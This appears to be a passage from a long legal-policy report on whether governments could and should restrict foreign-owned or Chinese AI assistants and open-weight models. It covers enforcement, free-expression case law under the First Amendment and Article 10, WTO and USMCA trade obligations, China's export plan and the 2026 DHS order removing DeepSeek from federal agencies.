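The TikTok law's approach of penalising app stores and hosting companies would probably work for AI apps. A few companies control most app downloads, and they tend to obey, as they did when they removed TikTok from their American app stores in January 2025. If they removed DeepSeek's app, many casual users wouldn't bother to open its website instead.

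Open weights are harder to control because once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can't delete or disable that copy, and a government can do so only if it finds the machine. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told CNBC that it is "ultimately impossible to ban" China's open models because the weights are freely available online, according to Slashdot.

He is right about recalling copies, but a government could still reduce their use. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many companies pay a host to run them. Airbnb uses American providers, and Cursor used Fireworks, according to Moonshot's statement. An order to those hosts would affect both products without anyone having to track down copies. Companies with their own hardware could keep running the model, but they would be breaking the law, and large companies with legal departments would mostly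 replace it.

Some smaller models, however, run on an ordinary laptop. Old copies also stay useful for longer than the pace of new releases suggests. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, the same base it had used for Composer 2, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A ban on new Chinese releases would therefore take time to reduce the number of products based on older ones.

Derivatives are the hardest to find, because a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", as the House Committee on Homeland Security warned in November. Users identified Composer 2 through leftover references to Kimi, which Cursor could have removed. Cursor's customers are also programmers, who are unusually likely to notice them. People using an insurance company's claims assistant would scrutinize it far less.

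Regulators could demand training records and penalize companies that lied. They could also compare a suspect model's answers with those of known Chinese models. That method works worst on a model with little slant left, such as the copy of DeepSeek-R1 that Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested on Amazon's servers. An undetected derivative of a Chinese model would escape a rule based on origin. It would do less harm to the public if it answered questions about China as an American model would, but auditors can only compare answers to the questions they thought to ask.

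## The free-expression objection

Even a perfectly enforced rule would keep people from an assistant that they had chosen to use. Opponents say this violates freedom of expression, even if the company is foreign and the answers are slanted. Their argument has four steps:

1. People have a right to receive ideas from abroad.
2. That right covers an assistant's answers, or at least access to the assistant.
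3. An ownership limit burdens the right.
4. A milder measure would protect the public well enough.

### The right to receive foreign ideas

In 1963 the US Post Office held back a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese news magazine, addressed to Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets. Under a 1962 law, customs officials examined unsealed mail from certain countries, and the Post Office detained anything they judged to be "communist political propaganda". It then sent the addressee a card. Anyone who didn't return the card within 20 days lost the item, and the Post Office assumed they didn't want similar ones either. The law exempted magazine subscriptions, so the burden was fairly small.

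In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down, without dissent, a law that required people to return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices reasoned that people would hesitate to tell the government in writing that they wanted such material, especially if they needed a security clearance or taught without tenure. Justice Brennan wrote in a concurrence that freedom to publish would achieve nothing if willing readers couldn't receive what was published. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, this was the first case to hold definitively that listeners have rights of their own, independent of the speaker's. It was also the first time the Court had struck down an act of Congress under the First Amendment.

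*Lamont* is a weaker precedent against an ownership rule than it looks, even though removing an app is a heavier burden than a reply card. Officials applied the 1962 law by reading the mail, whereas a rule about shareholders doesn't depend on what an assistant says. The government also defended the 1962 law weakly. Brennan noted that the government's brief disclaimed any large public interest of the kind that could justify a real restriction on expression, and argued that the card was merely inconvenient. The Court therefore didn't have to weigh a reader's rights against a serious claim about national security. When it faced such a claim in the TikTok case, it upheld the TikTok law as a way to protect users' data.

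### Who can claim the right

The foreign developer itself has a poor claim in an American court, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), concerned Congress's requirement that groups receiving American money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court had ruled in 2013 that this requirement violated the free speech of American groups, but in 2020 it held, by five votes to three, that the government could still impose it on their foreign affiliates. The majority treated each affiliate as a separate legal entity, even if it shared a name and logo with an American group. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that audiences hear such groups as one speaker, so the requirement distorted the American groups' own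 message.

Moonshot, in Beijing, therefore couldn't invoke the First Amendment against a ban on Kimi. If it set up a California subsidiary, that would be a separate American company with a better claim, though how much better is unsettled. Park finds in *Foreign Control and the Corporate Form* that courts have deferred heavily to national security arguments when the government restricts the speech of American subsidiaries under foreign control. *Bigger than TikTok* adds that courts have no consistent approach to foreign state-owned companies that speak to Americans directly online.

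American companies that build on Chinese models, such as Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, have speech rights of their own. A rule based on a model's origin would restrict their products, and they would have a much stronger claim against it than Moonshot would. The government would avoid their claims by regulating only foreign-controlled apps, though users could still sue under *Lamont*.

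### Whether a model's answers are speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies could moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But it also explained that the First Amendment protects the expressive choices a platform makes when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order.

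An assistant's developer arguably makes more choices than a platform does. It selects the training text, writes the standing instructions and decides which requests the model should refuse. But nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular answer. Justice Barrett raised this problem in a concurring opinion. She reasoned that if people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out a human choice. If they instead tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts are hateful, it is less clear that any human has made an expressive choice.

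Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch had similar doubts, according to Eugene Volokh's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that the First Amendment generally protects AI output. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien 2024) interprets *Moody* as protecting only the curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines, so companies would have to prove that their other choices are expressive.

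A trial judge in Florida soon had to apply these ideas to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her suit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Courthouse News reported. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind assistants.)

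The ruling was only a limited defeat for chatbot users. Conway said she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it, according to an Associated Press report published by the Free Speech Center. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so her order remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge.

FIRE, a free-speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the order has profound implications for how people communicate and find information, and argued that it breaks with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a more concrete worry that, if the First Amendment doesn't protect a chatbot's output, a legislature could order every chatbot to recognise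 only two genders, or only marriages between people of the same race.

That is a strong reason for courts to give the answers some protection, even if no human chose the words. The main opposing argument is about how much protection they deserve. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, Thayer (2026) argues that chatbots work like interactive search engines and should get much weaker protection than social media. But Thayer, who writes mainly about protecting children, still advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions.

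When a developer trains a model to refuse help with petitions in Chinese cities, the refusal carries out a human decision. Under Barrett's distinction, the refusal therefore looks more like an editor's choice than the model's advice on cooking rice does, so a government that proves the slant is deliberate also helps to prove that the answers are expressive.

But that editor is in China and may be acting under Chinese law. Barrett suggested that this could matter, because a law that overrides foreign executives' decisions might not need First Amendment review at all. The Freedom of the Press Foundation found this disturbing in *Supreme Court reaffirms press precedent in social media cases*, since the same reasoning could weaken the rights of foreign news outlets. The best answer to Barrett's suggestion is that users have their own right to receive information, which they keep even if the foreign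 editor has no First Amendment rights.

### Access to the assistant itself

Arun makes a different argument, that people have a right to foreign "communicative infrastructure", the tools they use to find, discuss and pass on ideas, including chatbot apps. This right would protect users even if courts decided that chatbots' answers aren't speech. Arun reads *Lamont* as a case about the postal service as well as a magazine, since a right to foreign ideas is of little use without a way to get them.

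Arun also argues that foreign tools are valuable because they are foreign. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, found new methods because they had limited access to advanced Nvidia chips. An app can affect people who never open it, because rivals copy its features and its content spreads elsewhere. A forced sale therefore burdens expression even if the app survives, since a new owner will have different priorities. Arun thinks the Supreme Court underestimated the harm of the TikTok law because it considered only the effects on the app's users.

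The law professor Josh Blackman takes nearly the opposite view. He accepts that some algorithmic output may deserve First Amendment review, but thinks protection becomes harder to justify as AI systems work with less human involvement. He makes this argument in the Volokh Conspiracy post where he called the case for banning DeepSeek stronger than the case against TikTok.

Arun's argument fits TikTok better than Kimi. Much of it concerns association, meaning how an app brings people into contact with each other, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't do this. Thayer compares a chatbot to a child's diary, which is not a public square. No court has adopted the right Arun argues for, and it would cover a great many foreign apps, though Arun accepts that governments may regulate the specific harms those apps cause.

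A bigger gap in Blackman's view is that it leaves out the rights of readers like Lamont. Many people also use assistants to draft letters, speeches and articles, which are their own expression. The ordinary right to receive information therefore supports most of the objection without a new right to infrastructure.

### Publishing and downloading weights

A person can also use a foreign model by downloading its weights, and the closest American precedents for that concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a different appeals court also treated code as speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.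 The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code. Nobody can read the billions of numbers they consist of, so publishing them is more like handing out a working machine than explaining how to build one. They still have some value as information, since researchers needed DeepSeek's published weights to show that its censorship was partly in the model itself.

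The stronger argument for protecting downloads is that the government has less reason to restrict them. A student who runs a small Qwen model offline on a laptop sends no data to China, so the reasoning used to uphold the TikTok law doesn't apply to her. To justify stopping her, the government would have to object to the model's answers or point to some danger in how it works, such as the insecure code that CrowdStrike found DeepSeek writing. Insecure code might be a reason to ban a model from a power company's control systems, but hardly from a student's laptop.

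A ban on downloading the weights would therefore probably be harder to defend than a ban on the app, even though the app's answers are more obviously speech. A ban on publishing the weights would also apply to Americans who release their own altered versions, and they could bring First Amendment claims that Moonshot can't.

### Whether a milder measure would do

In *Lamont*, Brennan wrote that government must limit itself to "the least intrusive regulations which are adequate for the purpose". But American courts can uphold a content-neutral law even if a milder one was available, which is how the TikTok law survived. Much therefore depends on whether a court believes an ownership rule is really neutral.

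Law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice* (2025) argues that the TikTok law was not primarily about data security. One of its sponsors, Mike Gallagher, called data security a serious threat but said that "the greater concern is the propaganda threat". The same package of laws also barred data brokers from sending Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries, so Congress evidently knew of a way to protect data without closing a forum for speech. Goldman fears that legislatures will learn to justify censorship as privacy protection. He adds that the findings about TikTok won't apply to other apps. A government that wanted to ban DeepSeek's app would need separate evidence about the data DeepSeek collects.

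The mildest measure is a label telling people where an assistant comes from. The Supreme Court's *Meese v. Keene* (1987) gives some support to such labels. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who work for foreign governments and other foreign clients to register and to label material meant to influence American policy. The act called this material "political propaganda", and Keene feared the phrase would damage him. A Gallup poll supported his concern, with 49% of adults saying they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who had shown films classified that way.

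The Court ruled against Keene by five votes to three. It said the problem in *Lamont* was that the Post Office had physically held back the mail, not that it had called the mail propaganda. Nobody had stopped Keene from showing the films, and disclosure gave his audience more information. The act applied to friendly countries as well as hostile ones, and the label that audiences saw didn't include the word "propaganda". But the Court ruled only on the act's use of the phrase "political propaganda". It didn't decide whether the labelling duty itself was constitutional, because a lower court had found that Keene lacked standing to challenge that duty, and that finding wasn't under review. The case helps a government that wants neutral labels on foreign models, but also opponents of a ban, who can point to labels as the milder alternative.

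### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

European courts would examine the same rule differently. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction is set out in a clear law, serves a purpose the article lists, such as national security, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights takes the last condition to mean that the restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim. Governments have some latitude, but judges usually consider whether a milder measure would have worked.

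The European court has also partly protected access to the tool. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), a Swiss company wanted to demonstrate its satellite dishes by showing a Soviet television channel. The Swiss authorities refused permission because the Soviet authorities hadn't consented. The court found a violation of Article 10, which it said covers the means of receiving information as well as its content. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), it let three legal academics challenge Turkey's block on YouTube, although they were only users, because the site had no equivalent for their purposes. They won because Turkish law didn't authorise blocking the entire site.

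A Kimi user would find it harder to show that no other assistant could meet their needs. Article 10 also allows states to license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises", but it doesn't mention AI assistants. The court still reviews how governments use their licensing powers, but a government that wanted to license assistants couldn't rely on that sentence to defend the requirement.

Suppose France required approval for any popular assistant whose developer was more than 25% foreign-owned, including ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. If they stayed available during review, the interference would be modest, and France might be able to justify it. If it then refused to approve ChatGPT, it would take away an assistant that millions of people had chosen, and it would need evidence that American ownership endangered them. Reports of political pressure on American developers probably wouldn't be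 enough without proof that the pressure had changed answers in a harmful way.

France would have better evidence against DeepSeek's app, because Chinese law regulates political answers and may give the authorities access to data. But Europe already has milder ways to protect data, such as fines like the one the Irish regulator imposed on TikTok. The EU ruling on RT would do little to help France in peacetime.

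### When the assistant is the censor

Supporters of a restriction might reply that a model also limits what people can learn if it hides information about the Great Firewall, so replacing it with an uncensored one would leave users freer. This reply has some force, because a reader may not notice what an assistant leaves out, whereas Lamont knew that the *Peking Review* came from Peking.

Most users can put the same question to another assistant within a minute. If a government removes Kimi, a Chinese assistant, they gain no answers they couldn't already get, but they lose its help with coding and homework, where there is little evidence of political slant. Researchers and journalists also lose an easy way to see how Chinese rules affect a model.

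American law also weighs against the reply. In *Moody*, Texas said it wanted to correct platforms that silenced conservative views. The Supreme Court answered that a state "cannot prohibit speech to improve or better balance the speech market". Moonshot couldn't claim that protection for itself, but its American users could argue that the government's aim is just as improper when the speaker is foreign. The government similarly argued in *Lamont* that the countries sending the propaganda kept American publications out. Justice Brennan replied that this could never justify "emulating the practice of restrictive regimes".

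The reply would be more convincing in a country where nearly everyone relied on one censored assistant, especially if it came built into their phones. Even there, a government could require phone makers to offer a choice of assistants, which would give people access to more answers without blocking any.

### Which restrictions would probably survive

These predictions assume peacetime and a government that can prove the facts it relies on.

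| Restriction | First Amendment | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label showing a model's origin | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Review of foreign stakes above 25%, with the assistant available meanwhile | Probably survives | May survive |
| Ban on an adversary-controlled app that sends data to the adversary's territory | Probably survives | May survive if data rules have failed |
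| The same ban when the data stay out of the adversary's reach | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Ban on domestic companies' use of foreign models | Doubtful, except for proven security flaws | Doubtful, with the same exception |
| Ban on publishing or downloading weights | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Ban on assistants whose answers favour a foreign government | Almost certainly fails | Probably fails |

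The ownership review is safest from a free-expression challenge when officials examine the investor and ignore the assistant's answers, and weakest when it leads to a refusal. If a regulator blocked SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, OpenAI could sue as an American company with speech rights, and the government would have to explain what danger a Japanese shareholder posed. The government could not rely on licence conditions, as the FCC can with broadcasters, because OpenAI has no licence. A refusal to approve Mistral's assistant would also be difficult to defend. Mistral, in Paris, has no First Amendment rights, but its American users do, and the government has little evidence that France would misuse their data or change the assistant's answers.

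The adversary-controlled app is the case most like TikTok, so the government would have a favourable precedent. It would still need to show that the app collected sensitive data on a significant scale, which would be easier for an assistant with 50 million American users than for one as little used as Kimi. If the developer moved its American data to servers that nobody in China could reach, the government would have to justify a ban by the slant of the app's answers, and a court would then probably apply strict scrutiny. A ban could still survive, because the appeals court in Washington upheld the TikTok law even assuming that strict scrutiny applied.

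## The trade objection, and what happens if every country adopts the rule

Mistral has no First Amendment rights, but the European Union could use its treaty rights on Mistral's behalf. Member governments of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can complain when another member breaks its trade promises. The promises that matter most for assistants are in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which took effect in 1995.

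### What the services treaty requires

The WTO's introduction, *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013), gives examples of the several ways a service can cross a border. If Mistral answers an Ohio student's question from a server in Paris, it is supplying a service across the border. If it opens an American subsidiary to run the assistant, it supplies the service through what the treaty calls a commercial presence. A country can promise to allow one without promising to allow the other.

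The first of three relevant duties is most-favoured-nation treatment, which requires a member to treat suppliers from every other member as well as it treats suppliers from any of them. It applies to nearly all services, apart from exemptions that countries claimed when they joined.

The other two duties, national treatment and market access, apply only in sectors that a country has listed in its schedule of commitments. National treatment means treating foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones. The market access duty forbids certain limits, such as a quota on the number of suppliers. A country can attach conditions to an entry. The United States, for example, listed radio and television but kept the foreign ownership limits of section 310 as a condition.

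The market access article in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* forbids a "maximum percentage limit on foreign shareholding". A fixed cap in a listed sector would be a plain breach. It is less clear whether the 25% rule for assistants would breach the article, because the regulator could approve any foreign share. The rule would still conflict with national treatment, since only companies with foreign owners would need approval. Refusing approval to an assistant run from abroad would also raise a market access problem. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body treated an American ban on online betting from abroad as a quota of zero.

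| Rule | Duty it most clearly breaks | Does the country's list matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on foreign shares | Market access | Yes |
| Approval above 25% | National treatment | Yes |
| Rule against adversary control or origin | Most-favoured-nation treatment | No |

Limiting the rule to foreign adversaries creates a different legal problem, because it treats Moonshot, a Chinese company, worse than Mistral, a French one. Of the four countries covered by the TikTok law, only China and Russia could complain to the WTO, since Iran and North Korea aren't members.

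### Computer service or audiovisual service

Whether a general ownership limit would breach trade commitments depends largely on which sector an assistant belongs to. Many governments left audiovisual services out of their commitments to protect their film and television industries. The WTO's *Audiovisual Services* (2010) counted only 30 members with any commitments in the sector, and 14 with commitments on radio and television services. The European Union, Canada and Australia had none.

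Governments were much more willing to open computer services. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) says that 116 members have made commitments on telecommunications and "about 60 per cent" on computer services. Even if that means 60% of the 116 rather than of all WTO members, it comes to about 70 members.

The lists rely on a United Nations classification from 1991, which has no entry for AI assistants. Peng's *Data-Driven Platform as Service* describes how lawyers have disagreed for years about whether a search engine counts as data processing, online information retrieval, advertising or something else. When China complained about the American orders against TikTok and WeChat in 2020, it named five sectors, including computer services and audiovisual services.

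The classification's own rules put a service in the category that describes it most specifically. If that doesn't settle the matter, a mixed service goes in the category that fits its essential character. An assistant that drafts letters, writes code and explains fractions is probably a computer service, most likely data processing. That is harder to argue for an app that mainly makes videos, and a country could argue that an assistant built to summarise the news is a news agency, which is a separate category. No WTO dispute has yet dealt directly with AI rules, so none of these answers is certain. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, calls the classification unresolved, though it argues that generative AI should generally count as a service and not as a good.

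A government can't escape its trade promises just by saying that nobody had AI assistants in mind in 1994. In *US–Gambling*, the United States argued that it had never meant to open its market to online betting, but the panel held that a promise to allow a service from abroad covers delivery over the internet. In *China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), China argued that its promise on distributing sound recordings covered only physical discs. The Appellate Body held that the meaning of such general terms can change over time, so the promise also covered online music. Peng points out that it is hard to tell when a new way of delivering an old service becomes a new service, and an assistant could be either.

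People who want ownership limits tend to stress that assistants resemble broadcasters. This would help their legal case in the EU, which made no audiovisual trade commitments. It would help less in the United States, which made commitments in all six audiovisual subsectors. The condition it attached for section 310 concerns broadcast licences, which assistants don't have.

### Public morals and public order

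A country whose ownership rule breaks a trade commitment can still defend the rule under one exception, which allows measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". A footnote limits the public order part to cases where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Protecting elections from covert foreign manipulation could plausibly qualify.

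A country with good reasons for a restriction may still have difficulty showing that it treats foreign and domestic companies equally. In *US–Gambling*, the Appellate Body accepted that the United States had good reasons to restrict online betting, including fraud and gambling by children, and that the ban was necessary. But American law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races, so the United States couldn't show that it applied the ban equally to foreigners, and it lost on that point.

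An ownership limit on assistants raises the same kind of problem as horse racing did. Suppose the United States banned the Kimi app because of slanted answers but let an American company offer the same open-weight model under another name. China would ask why the slant threatened public order only when a Chinese company supplied it. The United States could reply that the app also sends data to China, and the treaty has a separate exception for enforcing privacy laws. That reply supports a ban aimed at data transfers, as it did in the TikTok case, but it doesn't justify one aimed at the answers.

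*China–Publications* raises a different difficulty. China allowed only certain state-owned companies to import books, films and music, and said it needed them to check the content. It relied on the public morals exception in the treaty on goods, which uses similar words. The Appellate Body rejected the defence because Chinese officials could have checked the content themselves, whoever imported it. By the same logic, a government worried about an assistant's answers should test the answers rather than restrict who owns the company.

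A rule about shareholders has a better chance under the US First Amendment because it applies regardless of what the assistant says. But in a trade dispute, that also makes the rule look poorly matched to its purpose.

### Essential security

The treaty also lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security if the action relates to military supplies or nuclear materials, or is taken during a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each country can decide for itself when this exception applies.

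A WTO panel disagreed in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted goods travelling from Ukraine across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and invoked the matching exception in the treaty on goods. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, or a heightened crisis or instability, but not an ordinary political or economic dispute. In an emergency, the country has a lot of freedom, though its measure must have some plausible connection to its security. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly met the test.

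Ukraine could therefore ban a Russian assistant today with little legal risk. The United States would find it harder to justify banning a Chinese one. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of a rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China", finding that relations had not broken down far enough. The American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which is hard to reconcile with a claim of emergency. France would have almost no chance of using the exception against ChatGPT.

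But a ruling may not change anything. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A country that loses can therefore stall the ruling by appealing, as the United States did after the Hong Kong ruling. The EU, China and Brazil have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, so the treaty would probably constrain a Brazilian rule against Chinese assistants more than a similar American rule.

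### USMCA and the newer deals

Regional agreements may matter more, especially for countries that trade heavily with the United States. Many of them cover every service that a country hasn't expressly excluded, whereas the GATS lists name the services a country has agreed to open. *Beyond the main screen*, a study of audiovisual services in trade agreements, finds that countries promised far more in such deals than at the WTO, above all in bilateral deals with the United States. A government that kept television out of its GATS list may therefore have opened it to Americans in a later trade deal.

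The digital trade chapter of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) bars each country from treating a "digital product", such as a computer program or a text, less favorably because its developer or owner comes from one of the other two. An assistant app seems to fit that definition, so Mexico would probably break the rule if it applied a limit on foreign ownership to ChatGPT. It could still apply the limit to Kimi, because USMCA protects only North American products.

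Two exceptions in USMCA might allow the rule. Its security exception doesn't list the circumstances in which it applies, so a country has more room to judge for itself than under GATS. Canada can also exempt its cultural industries, but these are defined as publishing, film, music and broadcasting, and AI assistants do not fit easily into that definition. If Canada did use the exemption, the United States could retaliate with measures of equal commercial effect. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that the United States never joined, has a similar duty on digital products but excludes broadcasting.

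The Trump administration has since sought broader promises. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In November 2025, South Korea agreed that American companies would not face discrimination in its rules on digital services, including those for online platforms. Neither document is a detailed treaty, but a Korean ownership limit that applied mainly to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with South Korea's promise.

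### When other countries copy the rule

If every country required approval for popular assistants whose developers were more than 25% foreign-owned, the rule would apply to the DeepSeek app and Mistral in the United States. Almost everywhere else, it would apply first to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If countries instead adopted a rule limited to adversaries, each government would write its own list of adversaries, and China's would presumably include the United States.

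China hardly needs a new rule to keep out foreign AI assistants. It blocks ChatGPT, and the Interim Measures let the regulator have foreign services blocked if they don't comply with Chinese law. American companies also keep themselves out. In September 2025 Anthropic applied an ownership rule to its customers. It stopped serving any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by firms based in China or other places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products.

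President Putin said in November 2025 that Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign AI systems, and ordered a task force to promote Russian models. European governments have mostly spent money and enforced existing law. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 set aside about €1 billion and encouraged public bodies to consider European and open-source products. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. It had temporarily stopped ChatGPT in 2023, also over data protection. None of these measures depends on what percentage of a company foreigners own.

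The United States has threatened countries that go further. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against foreign taxes and regulations that burden American technology companies. In August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips, which would most hurt countries trying to build their own assistants. When the US trade representative criticised European digital rules in December, the office named Mistral among the European companies that might face restrictions in return. Canada had already dropped its digital services tax in June, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

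Copying the rule carries a further danger, because governments could trade approval for concessions. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount after Skydance promised, among other things, to appoint an ombudsman to examine complaints of bias at CBS. A government with less respect for free speech could approve ChatGPT on the understanding that it would stop writing limericks about the president. The Oversight Board found that some models already refuse such requests more often when they concern countries with harsh speech laws. A hundred approval systems could make that worse and would add direct state influence where there had been little.

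### China's reply and its export plan

The American order removing DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies became public on 19 October 2026. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "the overstretching of the concept of national security" (ABC News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm (Zhang, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026).

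The complaint about discrimination is legally weak because GATS exempts services that governments buy for their own use from all three duties described above. That exemption would not cover a ban on public use of DeepSeek's app.

Three days before the order became public, China had proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, so the proposal was probably not retaliation for the order. China's plan would restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) or certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The plan would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models since at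 least June, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

Under the plan, foreigners could go on using restricted models through apps, websites and paid interfaces for programmers. Technology that is already public would stay outside the controls, and AsiaOne reported that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. But a company that wanted to run a new and very large Chinese model on its own computers might have to wait for a licence from Beijing. For anyone worried about Chinese influence, this is the wrong way round, because running the model itself would let the company take over the data and the filter, which otherwise stay with the developer. Public consultation was due to close on 15 November, so the final rules may differ.

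### Price, choice and dependence

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what an ownership limit on assistants would cost, so any figure has to be pieced together. At the prices that Meinhold, the North Carolina executive, quoted (a handful of cents per million tokens against at least $30), a company that generated a billion tokens a month would pay at least $30,000 a month instead of perhaps $100. This is close to a worst case, because cheaper American models exist and many tasks don't need the best one.

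The total depends on how many companies would have to switch. Zhang cites a CNBC report that Chinese models have handled more than 30% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since early February 2026, and as much as 46%. OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around on price, so the share across all companies is probably lower. Also, only an origin rule would reach most of this use. The analysts Zhang quotes predict much higher costs for American agencies and contractors, but they give no figures, and Chinese state media has an obvious interest in the prediction.

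For a country with no strong developer of its own, losing access to good assistants is a bigger problem than price. If Kenya refused approval to every foreign-owned assistant, Kenyans would lose the leading ones and have little to replace them with. If it approved them all, it would have paid for a review that changed nothing. A small market is also less able than a large one to get concessions by threatening refusal. OpenAI, for example, would lose little by leaving Kenya.

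Yet a small country also has the most reason to fear dependence. It can't build a leading model quickly, and it has no say in the laws that govern the companies it relies on. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions, though Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court. China's export plan shows that a supplier in Beijing can become unavailable too. The risk of losing access is a better argument for some kind of rule than the fear of slanted answers, since it doesn't depend on showing that an assistant has changed anyone's political views.

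An ownership limit is still a poor remedy for dependence, because it can remove a foreign assistant without producing a local one. Switzerland took a different approach in September 2025, when two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with documented training data. It is far behind the leading models, but nobody abroad can switch it off. Singapore's national AI programme built one version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. That version would comply with any ownership limit, though a rule based on where a model was first developed would exclude it. It may carry some of the slant found in other Qwen models, but Singapore can test and retrain it, and can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides.

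## Disclosure, testing and procurement limits as alternatives

Premise 5 ends with the claim that no measure milder than a ban would be enough. A government could instead stop buying a model for its own offices, require companies to disclose which models they use, or test models and publish the results. All three measures let the public keep using the assistant, so they burden users much less than a ban would. The measures vary a lot in how much foreign influence they address.

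### The order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. The order became public in October. It relies on a 2018 law on security risks in government purchases and does not cover national security systems. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception if, for example, removal would disrupt a critical function. If that period began with the July order, it ended about four weeks before the public notice appeared.

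Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the department's reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to companies' systems. The company collects personal information from people who open accounts, and officials' prompts could reveal sensitive government work. DHS also says the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cites research that found critical flaws in the iPhone app. These reasons all concern data and security, so DHS did not have to judge DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan.

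The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Inside the government, it therefore restricts products by the model's origin, even when an American company runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. The department's reasons are weaker in that case, because no prompts go to China and only the worry about hidden flaws remains.

"Developed using" is also vague. It presumably includes a tool distilled from a DeepSeek model. It might also include an accounting program whose programmers had DeepSeek write some of the code, and an agency would have no easy way of knowing. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party uses as a major tracking problem. DHS encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic until they have removed everything. That would expose an app that contacts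 DeepSeek's servers, but not a renamed copy of the model running in an American data centre.

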